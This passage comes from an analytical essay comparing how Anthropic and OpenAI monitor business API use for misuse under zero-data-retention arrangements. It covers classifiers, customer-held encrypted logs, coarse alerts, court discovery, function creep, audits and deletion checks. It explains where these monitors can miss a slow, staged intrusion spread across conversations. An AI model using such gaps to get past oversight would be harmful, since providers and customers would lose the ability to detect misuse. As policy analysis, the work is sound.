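4. It sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

Anthropic's employees can't casually browse text that Anthropic doesn't hold, and a customer that loses trust in the company should be able to withdraw the keys. But this protection depends on which controls the customer turns on. If a business chose its own storage but not fully automated review, Anthropic's staff would presumably still read some flagged text.

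Sending flags to the customer works well when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, but it warns the attacker when the attacker is the customer. Anthropic would need its own signal to suspend such a customer, and it didn't specify in its announcement what it receives. Screening customers reduces the risk because few extortion gangs could successfully impersonate a large bank.

EFS is now running for some customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it as one of three arrangements the company offers on its API, alongside an older form of ZDR and one for health data. Anthropic does not appear to have published a technical paper on it.

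Anthropic has called storing data essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, yet it lets eligible customers use the same models without storage while they wait for EFS. It may consider these customers low-risk, or it may be able to tolerate the gap for a few months. Anthropic could help settle whether storage is essential by publishing how much misuse it found with and without stored data.

### Private Safety Processing

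OpenAI's system gives the provider a narrow signal and leaves the evidence with the customer. The steps below combine the announcement by OpenAI with Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's implementation guide:

1. A classifier checks each exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage for 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
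3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. Software looks for patterns across related records.
5. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity level.
6. The customer investigates and can send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the records, but OpenAI's software still has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between promising that employees can't see the data and promising that the company's systems can't.

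OpenAI began rolling out the system in phases on 22 September 2026, according to Convective, and has since produced a technical white paper. Some customers may get a weaker version called Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI can move a particular ZDR customer to this option for particular models after giving written notice.

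Safety Retention goes further by letting OpenAI keep a specific customer's flagged text and have staff read it, again after giving notice, if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI needs some power like this in case a customer starts attacking hospitals. But this power also means that a customer keeps the strongest protection only while OpenAI is satisfied with the customer's conduct.

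Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much safety these systems give up compared with a log that the provider holds and its staff can read.

### One attack over six weeks

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of what OpenAI hopes to detect: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

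In a hypothetical case, an intruder with a stolen login at an insurance company asks Claude or ChatGPT on day 1 about a flaw in a file-transfer program, on day 17 about remote access, and on day 38 about what a security product would notice. Meanwhile, the login's rightful owner keeps asking about spreadsheets and, one evening, asks about a rash. A court order arrives on day 40.

If the provider kept only scores, it would have three low ones that any IT worker might have earned.

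With a 30-day log, its software could compare the question from day 1 with the one from day 17, and the one from day 17 with the one from day 38. Unless something had flagged the first question, the software would have deleted it by day 31, so it would never have all three at once. The software could note on day 17 that the account seemed interested in breaking in, but that note would be one more safety record kept after its evidence had been deleted.

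Under PSP, detection depends on which exchanges the system stored. Let p be the chance that it stored any one of the three questions. It can compare two of them only if it stored the middle one and at least one of the others, which has a probability of:

**p × (1 − (1 − p)²)**

If the classifier flagged nothing and the sampling rule picked one exchange in ten, this would be about 2%. If a more sensitive classifier referred 60% of such questions, it would be about 50%. These rates are invented, and OpenAI's index might help connect exchanges in other ways, but the formula illustrates why detection is hard to combine with minimal storage. The first question becomes suspicious only after the second, so a system that stores only suspicious text will probably not have kept it. To be sure of keeping the first question, the system would have to store nearly everything.

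| Design | What it could detect | What the provider could hand over on day 40 | What the customer could hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Three weak signals | Scores, times and account | Any copies it made |
| Provider keeps text for 30 days | Links between neighbouring questions | All text since day 10, including the rash | Any copies it made |
| PSP with customer storage | Links between neighbouring questions, if it stored both | Index and any alert's category and severity | Stored records since day 10 |

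OpenAI's index could also show investigators which customer to ask. It is less clear whether a court could make OpenAI fetch the text from the customer's storage. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed this question. American civil discovery covers documents in a party's possession or "control", so lawyers could argue that a company whose software reads the records also controls them.

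### Five routes to reuse

The next table compares the designs against five ways a record could come to serve a new purpose. The entries for EFS and PSP assume the customer holds both the storage and the keys.

| Design | Staff misuse | Change of company policy | Court order | Breach | Wider safety signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Exposes scores | Past text is safe | Reaches scores | Exposes scores | No protection |
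| 30-day deletion | Exposes recent text | Exposes recent text | Reaches recent text, or more if the court suspends deletion | Exposes recent text | No protection |
| Clio | Analysts see summaries | Exposes stored chats | Reaches stored chats | Exposes stored chats | No protection |
| Purpose-bound access with a log | Deters and may reveal it | Company can rewrite the rules | Little protection | Some protection | No protection |
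| EFS | Blocks the provider's staff, not the customer's | Protects stored text | Reaches the customer | Moves the risk to the customer | No protection |
| PSP | Blocks the provider's staff, not the customer's | Protects stored text | Provider has alerts and an index; customer has the text | Moves most of the risk to the customer | No protection |

A provider should combine several of these limits. For example, deleting logs quickly reduces how much text exists, and purpose-bound access restricts who can open it.

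### Why encryption can't stop a wider signal

Encryption determines who can read stored text. The safety signal comes from software that already has permission to read it, so the provider can change what the software looks for without a new key. The provider might first look for cyberattacks and biological weapons, then add fraud, later copyright infringement, and eventually, at a government's request, extremism, all while the text stays in the customer's account under the customer's keys.

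The signal could also remain just as small. With eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible alerts, so each carries at most five bits of information. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from five bits, but an employer could learn from them that someone is organising a strike.

There is no evidence that either company has widened its signal in this way, but both have left themselves room to do so. Anthropic introduces its examples of serious misuse with the word "including", and at the time of the September comparison neither company had disclosed its detailed criteria. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", and companies that provide software usually also update it. Adding a category in a routine update would fit Koops's definition of function creep almost exactly.

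A contract would help more than a key because it could list the permitted categories, require notice before the provider adds one, and let the customer refuse. Attestation could then show whether the running software matches the version the customer approved. Employees would still have no say, and their employer might welcome a new category that they would strongly object to.

### Laws, audits and published counts

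Of the limits considered here, only a statute can reliably keep existing records out of court. COVIDSafe's criminal ban and the rules on cockpit recordings are possible models. A similar law for oversight logs could let prosecutors use safety-only records against the misuse that monitoring is meant to catch, but keep them out of divorce cases and staff appraisals. The law would have to define safety-only records strictly, or an AI company facing a lawsuit could relabel ordinary chat history as safety data to withhold it from the plaintiffs.

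Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps its promises about log use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, with secure access on site. Checking who else uses the logs is a separate task from evaluating whether monitoring works. An auditor would compare the access log with the case files, look for exports to other departments, and list every program that reads the data. OpenAI could add this to the assessors' work.

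Notice of a new purpose should come before the change and show the old and new wording side by side. OpenAI's promise to write to a business before withdrawing zero data retention is a good start, but it doesn't cover the employees whose prompts OpenAI would then keep.

Published counts should cover more than police referrals. A company could also report how often its staff opened safety-only records, for what purpose, and how many it disclosed to courts, even when a count is zero. If openings rose much faster than flags, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

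Deletion is the hardest promise to verify, since nobody can prove that no copy exists. A customer that holds the only encryption key can destroy it, but must still trust that the provider's software didn't keep a copy when it read the text. Auditors could plant marked conversations and look for them after the deletion date. If a company secretly kept a random 3% of what it should have deleted, the chance that at least one of 100 marked conversations survived would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, but the auditors would need enough access to find it.

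### What stronger limits cost

Limits like these can also protect wrongdoers and careless companies. Gogia argues in CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer, and that PSP doesn't give a business a full forensic record. A bank's security department can take on this work, but the dental clinic would have to rely on a manager who is already busy trying to open a backup.

False flags may also become harder to correct. Under PSP, a customer can use the stored text to appeal, but after 30 days that text may be gone while the alert still counts against the account.

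Accountability could suffer most. OpenAI's employees could debate the Tumbler Ridge account because they could read what its owner had written. If they had seen only a category and a severity level, they would have had little basis for a decision either way, and the victims' families would have had less evidence of what the company knew. Neither EFS nor PSP covers consumer accounts like that one. A business has staff who can read a flagged conversation in the provider's place, but when someone uses ChatGPT at home, nobody except the provider is there to read it.

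So banning human review in consumer products would be a mistake, at least for credible threats of violence. But companies could avoid some of the other harms fairly easily. A provider could give a flagged user a sealed copy of the conversation, which the user could open for an appeal. It could also delete each classifier score, such as the clinic's, along with the text that produced it, or as soon as a reviewer dismisses the flag. Engineers could still count false alarms by keeping the total without the clinic's name.
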